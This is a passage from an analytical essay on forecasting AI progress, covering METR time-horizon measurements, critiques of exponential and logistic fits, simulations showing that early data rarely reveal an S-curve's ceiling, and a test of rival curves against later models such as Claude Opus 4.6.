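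Ho and colleagues checked this on models that had both measurements. The best conversion was

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

in minutes, with an R² of 0.85. The table applies it to six models, using the original units of the index, so the horizons are conversions and differ from METR's own measurements.

| Model | Capability C | Gain over the row above | Converted horizon (minutes) | Gain over the row above |
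|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | – | 4 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.17 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.20 | 15 | 8 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.31 | 46 | 31 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 0.23 | 108 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.14 | 181 | 73 |

The step from o3 to GPT-5 is the smallest in the table when measured by the index, but the largest when measured in minutes. Any rise of 0.19 in C doubles the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that C rose by 0.55 a year at the frontier, which means the horizon doubled about every four months.

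Minutes have a true zero, so we can say that one horizon is twice as long as another. Lewis objects to the next step, which is to measure capability by the horizon. He gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. He concedes that this comparison may be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its margin of error was huge. But on any exponential, the latest doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

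Lewis suspects that the exponential comes from people rather than from AI. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a more able person may need a constant fraction of the time a less able one does. Studies of how long people take over test questions suggest this, and METR found its own engineers about ten times faster than the people it hired when both did tasks from METR's own work. If he is right, a "two-hour task" has that length only for a particular group of people, and the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what we ordinarily call ability. But he allows that time may be the right measure of ability, in which case a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate has become many orders of magnitude better at maths.

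### The argument over the METR plot

shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, made a stronger accusation, that the fitting method itself produces the exponential trend. The frontier in 2025 ran from one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Many of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs, whose topics are public and which AI companies train for anyway. One or two extra successes there would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. shash42 also recovered the exponential trend from each model's overall percentage score and a fixed slope, without looking at which tasks the model had solved, and concluded that it followed "almost tautologically" from the logistic assumption.

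Commenters on the post tested that last claim. One reader used no fixed curve and estimated success only from tasks of similar length. The margins of error widened, but the trend stayed much the same. A METR employee, speaking for himself, later replaced the logistic with a straight line on the log of task time and still got an exponential trend, though some of the fits were very bad. shash42 then wrote that he was starting to think the logistic fit did not matter.

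The employee's explanation was that METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale, that models' raw scores on the tasks rise at a roughly steady rate, and that models consistently find longer tasks harder. METR chose the spread of task lengths when it built the suite. Because each additional point of score multiplies the horizon by a constant factor, a steadily rising score must produce exponential growth in the horizon. By Lewis's count, the horizon doubles with about every six percentage points of score.

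The other two are facts about AI models that could have turned out differently. A commenter objected that solving one more task continues the trend only if it happens on time, and that a year without new successes would have flattened the line on any scale. When another commenter said METR had shown that human task times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a researcher who had helped build the suite corrected him. He said the team had deliberately covered a wide range of lengths, and its empirical work was mostly to show that success falls along a logistic curve as human time increases.

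We find this defence convincing for METR's tasks. It means that human time predicts which tasks a model will fail, and the arithmetic alone does not guarantee that. The exact curve is less certain. Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* fits the same data well with a constant chance of failure per minute of human time, so the success rate halves each time the task lengthens by h. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 25% of two-hour tasks instead of a third. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, METR reports that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. On visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software.

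The researcher also answered the complaint that doubling the horizon doesn't feel twice as good. A user steps in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more work to check and the failures are more complicated. He guessed that a doubling might speed up work on long tasks by a factor of only 1.2. On that guess, the horizon really is growing exponentially, but its usefulness is growing much more slowly.

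### What survives the criticism

The models mostly keep their order when the measure changes. Relabelling an axis never moves a better score below a worse one, and Lewis accepts that an index is good enough for ranking. But ranks can't show how fast models improve. In his example, a company that releases its next big model in one go raises the top rank by one, while a company that reaches the same model through a hundred small updates raises it by a hundred.

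The date on which an AI system first did a stated task under stated conditions also doesn't depend on the scale we use for capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another EA Forum post, recommends tracking such milestones directly and putting sample outputs side by side to show how much better models have become.

Differences and ratios in costs, speeds and error rates are meaningful because dollars, seconds and failures per thousand attempts have a true zero and equal units. The 44-fold fall in the compute needed for a fixed ImageNet score is one such ratio. It measures efficiency, and doesn't imply that 44 times the compute would make a system 44 times as capable.

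Lewis thinks money is the least bad overall measure of AI progress, because what people will pay for a better model shows how much they value it. But a trend measured in money won't necessarily last. One reader replied that if the current trend continued, the revenue of the AI company Anthropic would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

### Three checks before reading the curve

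It is better to choose the measure before looking at the trend, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can find a straight line, an exponential or a slowdown in the same models. METR's forecast meets this standard better than most because it specifies a measure, a 50% success rate, a threshold of 167 working hours and a date of 2030. Later data can prove it wrong even if people disagree about what capability is.

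It is better to measure progress in natural units and state claims in those units. For example, METR's tasks can test the claim that the time horizon doubles every four months. Saying that "AI doubles every four months" also requires an argument about how the horizon relates to whatever the speaker means by AI.

The next step is to test the conclusion on another measure. In the table above, "GPT-5 is better than o3" holds in both columns, but "Progress slowed between o3 and GPT-5" does not, even before considering release dates. The gain is smaller than the previous one in index units but larger in minutes. The second measure should also be as independent of the first as possible. Epoch's index and METR's horizon are both calculated from test results using a logistic curve, and both rely on harder, newer tests for the latest models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a matching change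 in costs or in error rates at work.

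## What early data can say about a coming slowdown

Curve-fitting software can fit the logistic equation to a few readings and estimate the growth rate, the ceiling and the date of the inflection point, when growth starts to slow. If the readings all come from the early part of the curve, the estimated growth rate is usually about right, but the ceiling and the date are close to guesswork and tend to err in the same direction.

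### Why the ceiling is hard to see

Take a logistic curve that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 100. Its level at time t is

y = 100/(1 + 99e^(−kt))

and the matching exponential, with the same start and the same k, is e^(kt). On any date the exponential is higher by a factor of 99/(100 − y). When the logistic curve reaches 10, that factor is 99/90, or 1.1, so the exponential stands at 11. At the inflection point the two curves stand at 50 and 99.

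| Logistic curve | Exponential on the same date | Growth rate as a share of k | Effect on the reading of 1% faster growth | Effect on the reading of a 1% higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 98% | +0.7% | +0.01% |
| 10 | 11 | 90% | +2.2% | +0.09% |
| 25 | 33 | 75% | +2.6% | +0.24% |
| 50 | 99 | 50% | +2.3% | +0.49% |
| 75 | 297 | 25% | +1.4% | +0.75% |
| 90 | 891 | 10% | +0.7% | +0.90% |

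The last two columns come from differentiating the logistic formula, as *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* does. When the curve is at 10, its value is about 24 times as sensitive to the growth rate as to the ceiling. The ceiling matters more only near the top of the curve.

Suppose an analyst knows that the curve is logistic, where it started and exactly how fast it grows, and estimates its ceiling from one reading taken when the true value is 10. An exact reading gives a ceiling of 100. A reading 5% too low gives 63, and one 5% too high gives 210. A reading 10% too high matches pure exponential growth, so it gives no ceiling at all. At the inflection point, the same 5% errors would move the estimate only to 90 or 111.

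In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the growth rate from the same readings, which makes a coming slowdown harder to detect. An exponential with a doubling time 4% longer than the logistic curve's initial doubling time also goes from 1 to 10 over the same period, and it stays within 3% of the logistic curve throughout. By the logistic curve's inflection point, the exponential has reached 82, compared with 50 for the logistic.

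Even at the inflection point, where the growth rate has fallen by half, the logistic curve is only a factor of two below the matching exponential. Noisy data can hide a gap of that size. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from less than half its estimated time horizon to more than four times it. A series of readings gives more information than a single one, but between 1% and 50% of its ceiling, the logistic curve still differs from a straight line on a log scale by at most 31%.

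The next table shows four curves that started at 1 on the same date with the same k but have different ceilings. "Today" is the date when the curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches 10, and the unit of time is the exponential's doubling time.

| Ceiling | Today | 1 doubling time later | 2 later | 4 later | 8 later | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.2 | 15 | 24 | 39 | 49 | 2.2 doubling times from today |
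| 100 | 10 | 18 | 31 | 64 | 97 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 10.5 | 20 | 36 | 94 | 187 | 4.2 |
| None | 11 | 22 | 44 | 176 | 2,816 | Never |

Today's readings differ by at most 20%. One doubling time ahead, the forecasts differ by less than a factor of 1.5, so early data support short forecasts if the curve is logistic. But eight doubling times ahead, the highest forecast is 57 times the lowest.

For a given early curve, each doubling of the ceiling delays the inflection point by one doubling time. Far below the ceiling L, the logistic formula reduces to y ≈ L·e^(k(t − t0)), where k is the growth rate and t0 is the date of the inflection point. Doubling L and moving t0 one doubling time later leaves the early curve almost unchanged, so early data cannot determine L or t0 separately. But someone who knows the ceiling only to within a factor of ten can still place the inflection point within 3.3 doubling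 times.

### Slowdowns that give no warning

With perfect readings, even the tiny early gap between the curves would be enough, because three exact values determine a logistic curve completely. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this is little comfort. They write the equation of a general S-curve as

y' = k·H(y)·y

where H(y), the damping term, is the share of the original growth rate left when the quantity has reached y. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The inflection point comes where H(y)·y is greatest. On the logistic curve H is the straight line 1 − y/L, and anyone who measures the beginning of a straight line precisely can extend it to zero. But nothing obliges a real process to slow in a straight line.

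Their example of a different damping term is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

which means that H stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. Until then the curve is a pure exponential. Curves from this family with the same start and growth rate but ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are identical up to a level of 50, and no number of perfect readings below 50 could tell them apart. If the doubling time is a year, the first curve goes from 50 to 80 in the following year and to 94 the year after, while the second goes to 100 and 200. The slowdown begins at the inflection point itself, with no earlier bend to detect.

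This can happen whenever the early growth comes from a different group than the later growth. Marketing textbooks divide the buyers of a new technology into innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. Early sales go entirely to the first two groups. If the majority behaves differently, those sales can't be used to predict the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, giving the groups different immunity and incubation periods in each epidemic. The two epidemics had the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

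Even data up to the inflection point may not be enough to determine the ceiling. In another of their examples, several curves follow the same path to an inflection point at 0.5, then diverge because their damping terms fall at different speeds. By our arithmetic, their ceilings range from 0.67 to 1. Choosing the logistic curve because it has only three parameters hides this uncertainty without reducing it, a result the team calls "spurious certainty".

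### Fitting curves to simulated data

Researchers can test the fits on simulated data, because they know the true ceiling. Cook, who gave the earlier warning about extending exponentials, did this in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (December 2025). He made the task as easy as he could by assuming that the curve was certainly logistic and that only the ceiling mattered. He set the true ceiling at 1 and the inflection point at time 0. He then drew 16 random points between times −5 and −2, when the curve climbs from 0.7% to 12% of its ceiling, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. He planned to repeat the fit 1,000 times, but the software stopped with an error because it could not find a best curve.

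The fit failed again with points up to the inflection point. With points up to time 2, where the curve has reached 88% of its ceiling, the fits worked and gave ceilings from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to time 3, at 95%, the range was 0.90 to 1.18. More points narrowed the range when the fit worked, but did not make the failed fits work. One reader of the post tried 10,000 observations from the left tail with a method that always gives an answer. The estimated growth rate was between 0.91 and 1.01, against a true value of 1. The ceiling and the date of the inflection point remained poorly determined, because a change in one could offset a change in the other.

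Sandberg and colleagues used only five points, at times −5 to −1, from the same curve with the same amount of noise. They started with every ceiling from 0 to 2 equally likely and updated on the five readings. Over 500 repetitions, the mean estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. They conclude that knowing the growth rate made the estimate more than twice as close to the true ceiling.

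We are less impressed by this improvement. The starting assumption already had a mean of 1, so an analyst who ignored the data would have got the ceiling exactly right. The standard deviation of the estimates was also larger when the growth rate was known (0.19 against 0.14). If those figures describe the spread between runs, as they seem to, a typical estimate missed by about 0.19 when the growth rate was known and 0.18 when it wasn't. The test is better evidence of bias, because five noisy early points pulled the average estimate below the true ceiling.

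*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports a much larger simulation, in which Modis and Alain Debecker fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data and tabulated the errors. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) describes the same study but gives the confidence as 95%.

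That seems far better than Cook's result, in which data up to half the ceiling were not enough for an answer. Much of the difference probably comes from the noise. An error of 10% of each point's value is small when the curve is low, so the early readings remain informative. Cook's noise was 5% of the ceiling at every point, about seven times the level of the curve at time −5. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the errors in a real series grow with its level or stay the same size.

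Modis's rule is also hard to apply, because an analyst who doesn't know the ceiling has to use the fitted one to judge whether the data cover half the curve. As the next results show, fits made too early often put the ceiling at about twice the current level, so the data can appear to cover half the curve when they don't.

### Fitted turning points that stay close to the present

Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as each day's cases came in. The fitted inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived, around day 20. The fitted ceiling also kept rising, and tended to be about twice the current number of cases. These are the same error, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection point. An analyst who refits such a series every week may therefore conclude every week that growth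 is about to slow.

Modis warns of the same bias after doing about 15,000 to 20,000 fits. In his experience, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. Marketing researchers found the same bias independently. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) note in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* that studies of how new products spread often estimate a ceiling close to the number of adopters in the last period observed.

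The Covid-19 pandemic produced several forecasts of this kind. Lee, Lei and Mallick, in *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (2020), knew that early data were unreliable and drew on other countries' curves to compensate. Their central estimate was still that the United States would have 1,760,569 cases in total, 99% of them by 16 July 2020. Sandberg and colleagues cite this forecast as too optimistic. They also discuss another team's prediction of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 the actual number was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues find the same pattern in decades of forecasts that oil production was about to peak.

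Uncertainty about a curve's final level does not always shrink steadily as data accumulate. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulated an epidemic with a final size of 20,000 cases and fitted a generalised logistic curve to longer and longer stretches of it, 500 times for each stretch. The final size was the least certain of the three parameters. With noisier data, its margin of error sometimes grew as the epidemic began to slow, then fell sharply once the fit included data from after the peak in new cases, which is the inflection point of the total. In their simulations of other epidemic models, short records sometimes gave narrow margins of error that excluded the true value, so a small error bar on an early fit is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

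### A bend that leads to slower exponential growth

The curves so far had ceilings that the data didn't reveal, but growth can also slow visibly and then continue exponentially at a lower rate. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this in a model of an epidemic under lockdown. As people go into confinement, the curve of active cases bends downwards on a log scale, whether or not the lockdown is strict enough to stop the growth. Cases then peak and fall if it is strict enough, but if it is slightly too loose they settle into a second exponential, which continues until the virus starts to run out of people to infect.

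Their central values for Spain show that growth can slow sharply without leading to a peak. Before the lockdown, cases in the model double every 1.7 days. Under lockdown, growth slows until cases double about once a month, then continues at that rate. On a chart of the first few weeks, this would look very much like cases approaching a ceiling.

Fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, the model gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the forecast may still have been sound, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March and the data could not reflect that. Even with three weeks of data from after the peak, the estimated date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

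Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to artificial data without any noise, and the range of possible futures remained wide. Three readings known to be exact would determine a logistic curve. But the fitting method assumes scatter of unknown size, as any method for real data must, and smooth data don't prove that the readings are exact.

### Ignorance in both directions

People who expect growth to continue often point out that the data show no sign of a slowdown. This is a good argument if the curve is logistic. In that case, if we know the growth rate from another source and the latest reading is within 5% of the exponential, the ceiling must be at least about 20 times the current level. If growth doesn't start to slow until it reaches half the ceiling, the same record guarantees only that the ceiling is at least about twice the current level. If the slowdown starts even later, the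 record guarantees only that the ceiling is above the current level. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* reports this last result for simulated clusters of cells. The 22 measurements from the first five days of growth establish that the maximum size exceeds the sizes observed so far, but they set no upper limit on it.

The opposite argument is that the slowdown must be near because nothing grows for ever. This argument also needs an estimate of the ceiling, which early data don't provide. An S-curve fitted to those data may appear to provide one, but the estimate may only reflect the bias towards the present. Early data neither show that a slowdown is coming nor rule one out, so forecasters on either side need evidence from outside the curve.

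### When an S-curve fit can help

Modis thinks S-curves deserve more trust than this, under certain conditions. Whatever is growing must be able to multiply, as a population or the sales of a popular product do, and it must compete for a limited resource. It should also remain the same kind of thing as it grows. If the data already fit a large part of an S-curve, he accepts that as an argument in itself, though he prefers to know the mechanism too.

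Marketing managers used to ask one S-curve forecaster what would happen to his forecast if a competitor brought out a powerful new product. He asked how often that had happened during the years covered by the data. The answer was always "many times", so the curve already reflected such launches. This argument is reasonable for a long record but much weaker for a short one, which covers few of the events that could change the trend. He also concedes that the forecaster's judgement is decisive. For example, fitting an S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue assumes the company is permanent, while fitting one to its cumulative revenue assumes it is a passing phenomenon, and the two forecasts differ dramatically.

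A slowdown is easiest to predict from early data when the ceiling is known from another source. The same reader who tried 10,000 early observations on Cook's problem notes that, with the ceiling and growth rate fixed, one can estimate the date of the inflection point from the left tail alone. A disease cannot infect more people than the population P, and in the simplest epidemic model new infections start to decline once P(1 − 1/R0) people have been infected. R0 is the number of people each case infects at the start, so the decline begins after a third of the population has been infected if R0 is 1.5, and after two-thirds if it is 3. For a new disease, though, early estimates of R0 are very uncertain.

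Some forecasters treat predictions as reliable once a curve has passed a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues would trust this rule only if the ceiling comes from independent evidence, because the ceilings estimated in the study that proposed it were far too low. The ceiling must also apply to the thing being forecast. The 100% limit on a benchmark score, for example, applies only to the test and not to the ability it measures.

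Knowing the mechanism helps most when we can use it to predict how growth will slow. If H(y)·y is symmetrical, as on the logistic curve, the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point. On a Gompertz curve, it is about 2.7 times that level. An analyst who has seen the inflection point but doesn't know which curve applies can misjudge the ceiling by more than a third. Waiting for readings well past that point helps more, and a sustained fall in the amount added per period is the sign that growth has passed it.

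Decisions often can't wait that long, and then it is better to report a range of ceilings than only the best fit. Modis fits the data several times with different weights, usually favouring the recent points, and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping starts strong and then eases, in which case it is closer to an upper bound.

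The start and growth rate are known for the curve that stands at 10, but the reading could be off by 10%. A logistic fit therefore allows any ceiling from 45 upwards. One doubling time from now, the level would be between 15 and 22, and the inflection point would be at least two doubling times away. If damping can set in suddenly, the inflection point could come at any time.

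## Testing rival curves on later data: the dispute over AI time horizons

Forecasters who disagree about a trend can settle part of the argument by each fitting a curve to today's data and seeing which curve is closer to later measurements. If the series is long enough, they can test the curves without waiting by fitting them to the earlier data and comparing their predictions with the rest. Both are held-out tests, which judge a curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. A close fit to the data used to draw the curve is much weaker evidence, because extra adjustable parameters improve that fit even if they correspond to nothing real. A polynomial with fifteen parameters can pass exactly through fifteen points and still give an absurd value for the sixteenth.

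METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, is a good case for testing rival curves. Since March 2025, researchers have published several incompatible curves for it, and AI companies have kept releasing models against which the curves can be checked. METR has also revised its measurements, which makes it harder to judge the curves' predictions.

### Two speeds from one data set

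The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster pace at a doubling every four months. The later commentary *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported the faster trend. Both trends are exponential, but the horizon grows about 3.3 times a year if it doubles every seven months and eight times a year if it doubles every four.

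Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. By the time GPT-5 came out on 7 August, that would have grown to 95 minutes if horizons doubled every seven months, or 142 if they doubled every four. METR measured 138 minutes for GPT-5, close to the four-month forecast, but the confidence interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so it included both forecasts.

In January 2026, METR reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. Doubling every seven months would have given growth of 2.4 times, and doubling every four months 4.8 times. The four-month trend predicted better, even though it was based on little more than a year of data and the seven-month trend on six years.

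### How METR revised the series

At the end of that month, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-measured 14 models. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

| Model | Horizon on the old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the new tasks (minutes) | Change |
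|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR measured the same models on new tasks, and the older ones came out weaker and the newer ones stronger than before, so the trend became steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks and 61-fold on the new ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but that figure still uses the old measurements for models from before 2023. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two series measure slightly different things.

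On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its software had penalised steep success curves, which made every model's fitted curve a little too flat. This tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones. METR explained later that month that removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The January doubling times are therefore probably a little too short.

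After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of what it couldn't do. Excluding METR's public tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

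### A logistic curve through the same points

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged the exponential reading altogether in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's old horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. METR's paper had said that such a fit puts the inflection point far in the future, but their fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes.

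METR's measurements on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4. The fitted ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point, so we estimate it at about 200 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve: METR has seen no sign of slower growth, and ceilings fitted to early data are unstable, as the simulations showed. But Ge and colleagues had found an inflection point in METR's measurements, mainly because of the scale on which they measured errors.

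### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Suppose a curve overestimates the time horizons of both the first GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) and GPT-5 (138 minutes) by 20%. The errors are 1.1 and 28 minutes, so after squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 650 times as much. In logarithms, both errors are ln 1.2, or about 0.18, and count equally.

A fit that minimises squared errors in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Putting GPT-4 at twice its measured horizon would add the same penalty as being 4% off on GPT-5. Measured in minutes, the horizons of the 2025 models rose in nearly a straight line, like the middle of an S-curve. On a logarithmic scale, 2025 is a short stretch at the end of a long line that starts in 2019, and a fit gives every model on that line equal weight.

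Fitting by squared errors in minutes works best when measurements are off by the same number of minutes at every level, and fitting on a logarithmic scale works best when they are off by the same percentage. METR's old confidence intervals ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. The upper limit is 4.1 times the lower one in both cases, so the errors are proportional and logarithms are the better choice. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit was more than eleven times the lower one. The newest models should therefore get, if anything, less weight than the others, but fitting in minutes gives them nearly all of it.

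The typical miss of 5 minutes is also too small to mean much, given that METR's change of tasks alone moved its estimate for GPT-5 by 76 minutes. The comparison between 27 and 340 was uneven too, because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR had chosen its curve to minimise errors in logarithms. Both curves were then scored in minutes, on the same data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair.

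### A product of S-curves

Their other model is more interesting because it has a mechanism. Since OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024, companies have trained "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

h = γ1·b·(1 + γ2·r)

Here h is the horizon, b is the ability of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, gains from reasoning took over just as base models began to level off, so the combined growth looked like one unbroken exponential.

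They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and α is the gap between inflection points, which must be at least 2. Early on, all k components grow exponentially and their product grows like e^(kx). Each component stops contributing once it saturates, so after j have saturated, the growth rate is roughly k − j. With three components that each start at 1% a week, the product grows by about 3% a week, then 2%, then 1%, and then hardly at all. On a log scale, the line starts straight, bends downwards and ends flat.

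The theorem holds for a fixed list of components, and adding a new one restarts growth. Ge and colleagues likewise say that progress in their model levels off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. The better question is therefore how likely such a breakthrough is. The theorem can't be used to estimate this, and they leave it to people who know the field.

The theorem also doesn't match the order of events in METR's series, where growth was slower before 2024 than after. It assumes that all the components are growing from the start, so the percentage growth rate can only fall. The fitted model can fit this pattern because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute nothing until it arrives and then speed up growth. But if components can arrive late and speed up growth, a forecaster has to predict their arrival as well as saturation.

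The reported errors also don't show that S-curves are the right components. The product of S-curves had a mean squared error of 204, while the same model with exponentials in place of S-curves had 2,875. But when γ2 is zero, the exponential version becomes a plain exponential like METR's, which had an error of 340. If the exponential version had been fitted to minimize this error, it could not have done so much worse than the plain exponential. Ge and colleagues instead fitted these models to pass-or-fail results on individual tasks and only afterwards measured their errors in minutes, so the ranking partly reflects that mismatch.

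They acknowledge most of these limits. They evaluated every curve on the data used to fit it, their product model has more parameters than METR's line, and nobody has validated the assumption that the components multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say their alternative deserves similar consideration. They turned the work into a position paper, *Position*, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. In the February title they had asked whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, and in the full title of *Position* they assert that the growth is not exponential. In the abstract they repeat that the inflection point has passed and call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts, but they don't discuss the models released since the February paper.

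### What the next models ruled out

On 19 December 2025, before the February paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks. That was well above the curve's ceiling of about 200 minutes, but the paper's data end one model earlier. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 began at 110 minutes, so this estimate alone could not rule out the curve.

Claude Opus 4.6 was a better test of the rival curves. The table starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes on the new tasks and extends each trend by six months. We raised the logistic curve's ceiling by 55%, the same percentage by which the new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon.

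| Trend from August 2025 | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve, at its ceiling | about 5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.8 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 9.4 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 14.8 hours |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

The logistic curve did worst, predicting less than half the measured value. METR's original seven-month trend and the product of S-curves also fell well short. Ge and colleagues had found that the product of S-curves was close to METR's projection until about 3 July 2026. Someone determined to defend the logistic curve could still have done so for a few more weeks. METR tried several combinations of private tasks, other success curves and corrections for noise in the task lengths, and the lowest resulting estimate for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 9 minutes, almost exactly at the rescaled ceiling.

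Then, on 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described this as the upper edge of METR's range, and METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate therefore doesn't help in choosing between doubling times of 89 and 131 days. But the logistic curve could be right only if the true horizon were less than a third of the estimate.

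So the curve with an inflection point in June 2025 is wrong. Nothing here rules out a logistic curve with a much higher ceiling, and refitting to the longer series would produce a later inflection point. The product of S-curves also remains possible. It almost matched METR's exponential up to July 2026, so results from models released before then could not distinguish the two. Ge and colleagues' criticism that exponential forecasts are fragile has held up better than their curve, since METR's own doubling time ranges from 89 to 196 days depending on the starting year.

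### The months after July 2026

If the fit is right, reasoning was at half its ceiling in June 2026 and base ability had mostly levelled off, which leaves room for roughly one more doubling. The 196-day trend from GPT-5 gives about 11 hours for early July, so the product model's ceiling on the new tasks would be near 23 hours.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news site The Information and writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or about 40 hours, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that figure holds up, it rules out the fitted product model too, though not the idea that components saturate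 one after another. We treat it with some caution because Faisal got it second-hand and METR had again added longer tasks. The update's full title also adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Data from inside companies look less exponential. According to the November essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is evidence against using METR's trend to forecast office work, though it doesn't contradict the trend itself, which concerns self-contained tasks that a program can score. A held-out test on METR's tasks would not have revealed the problem.

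### Epoch's test of eight curves

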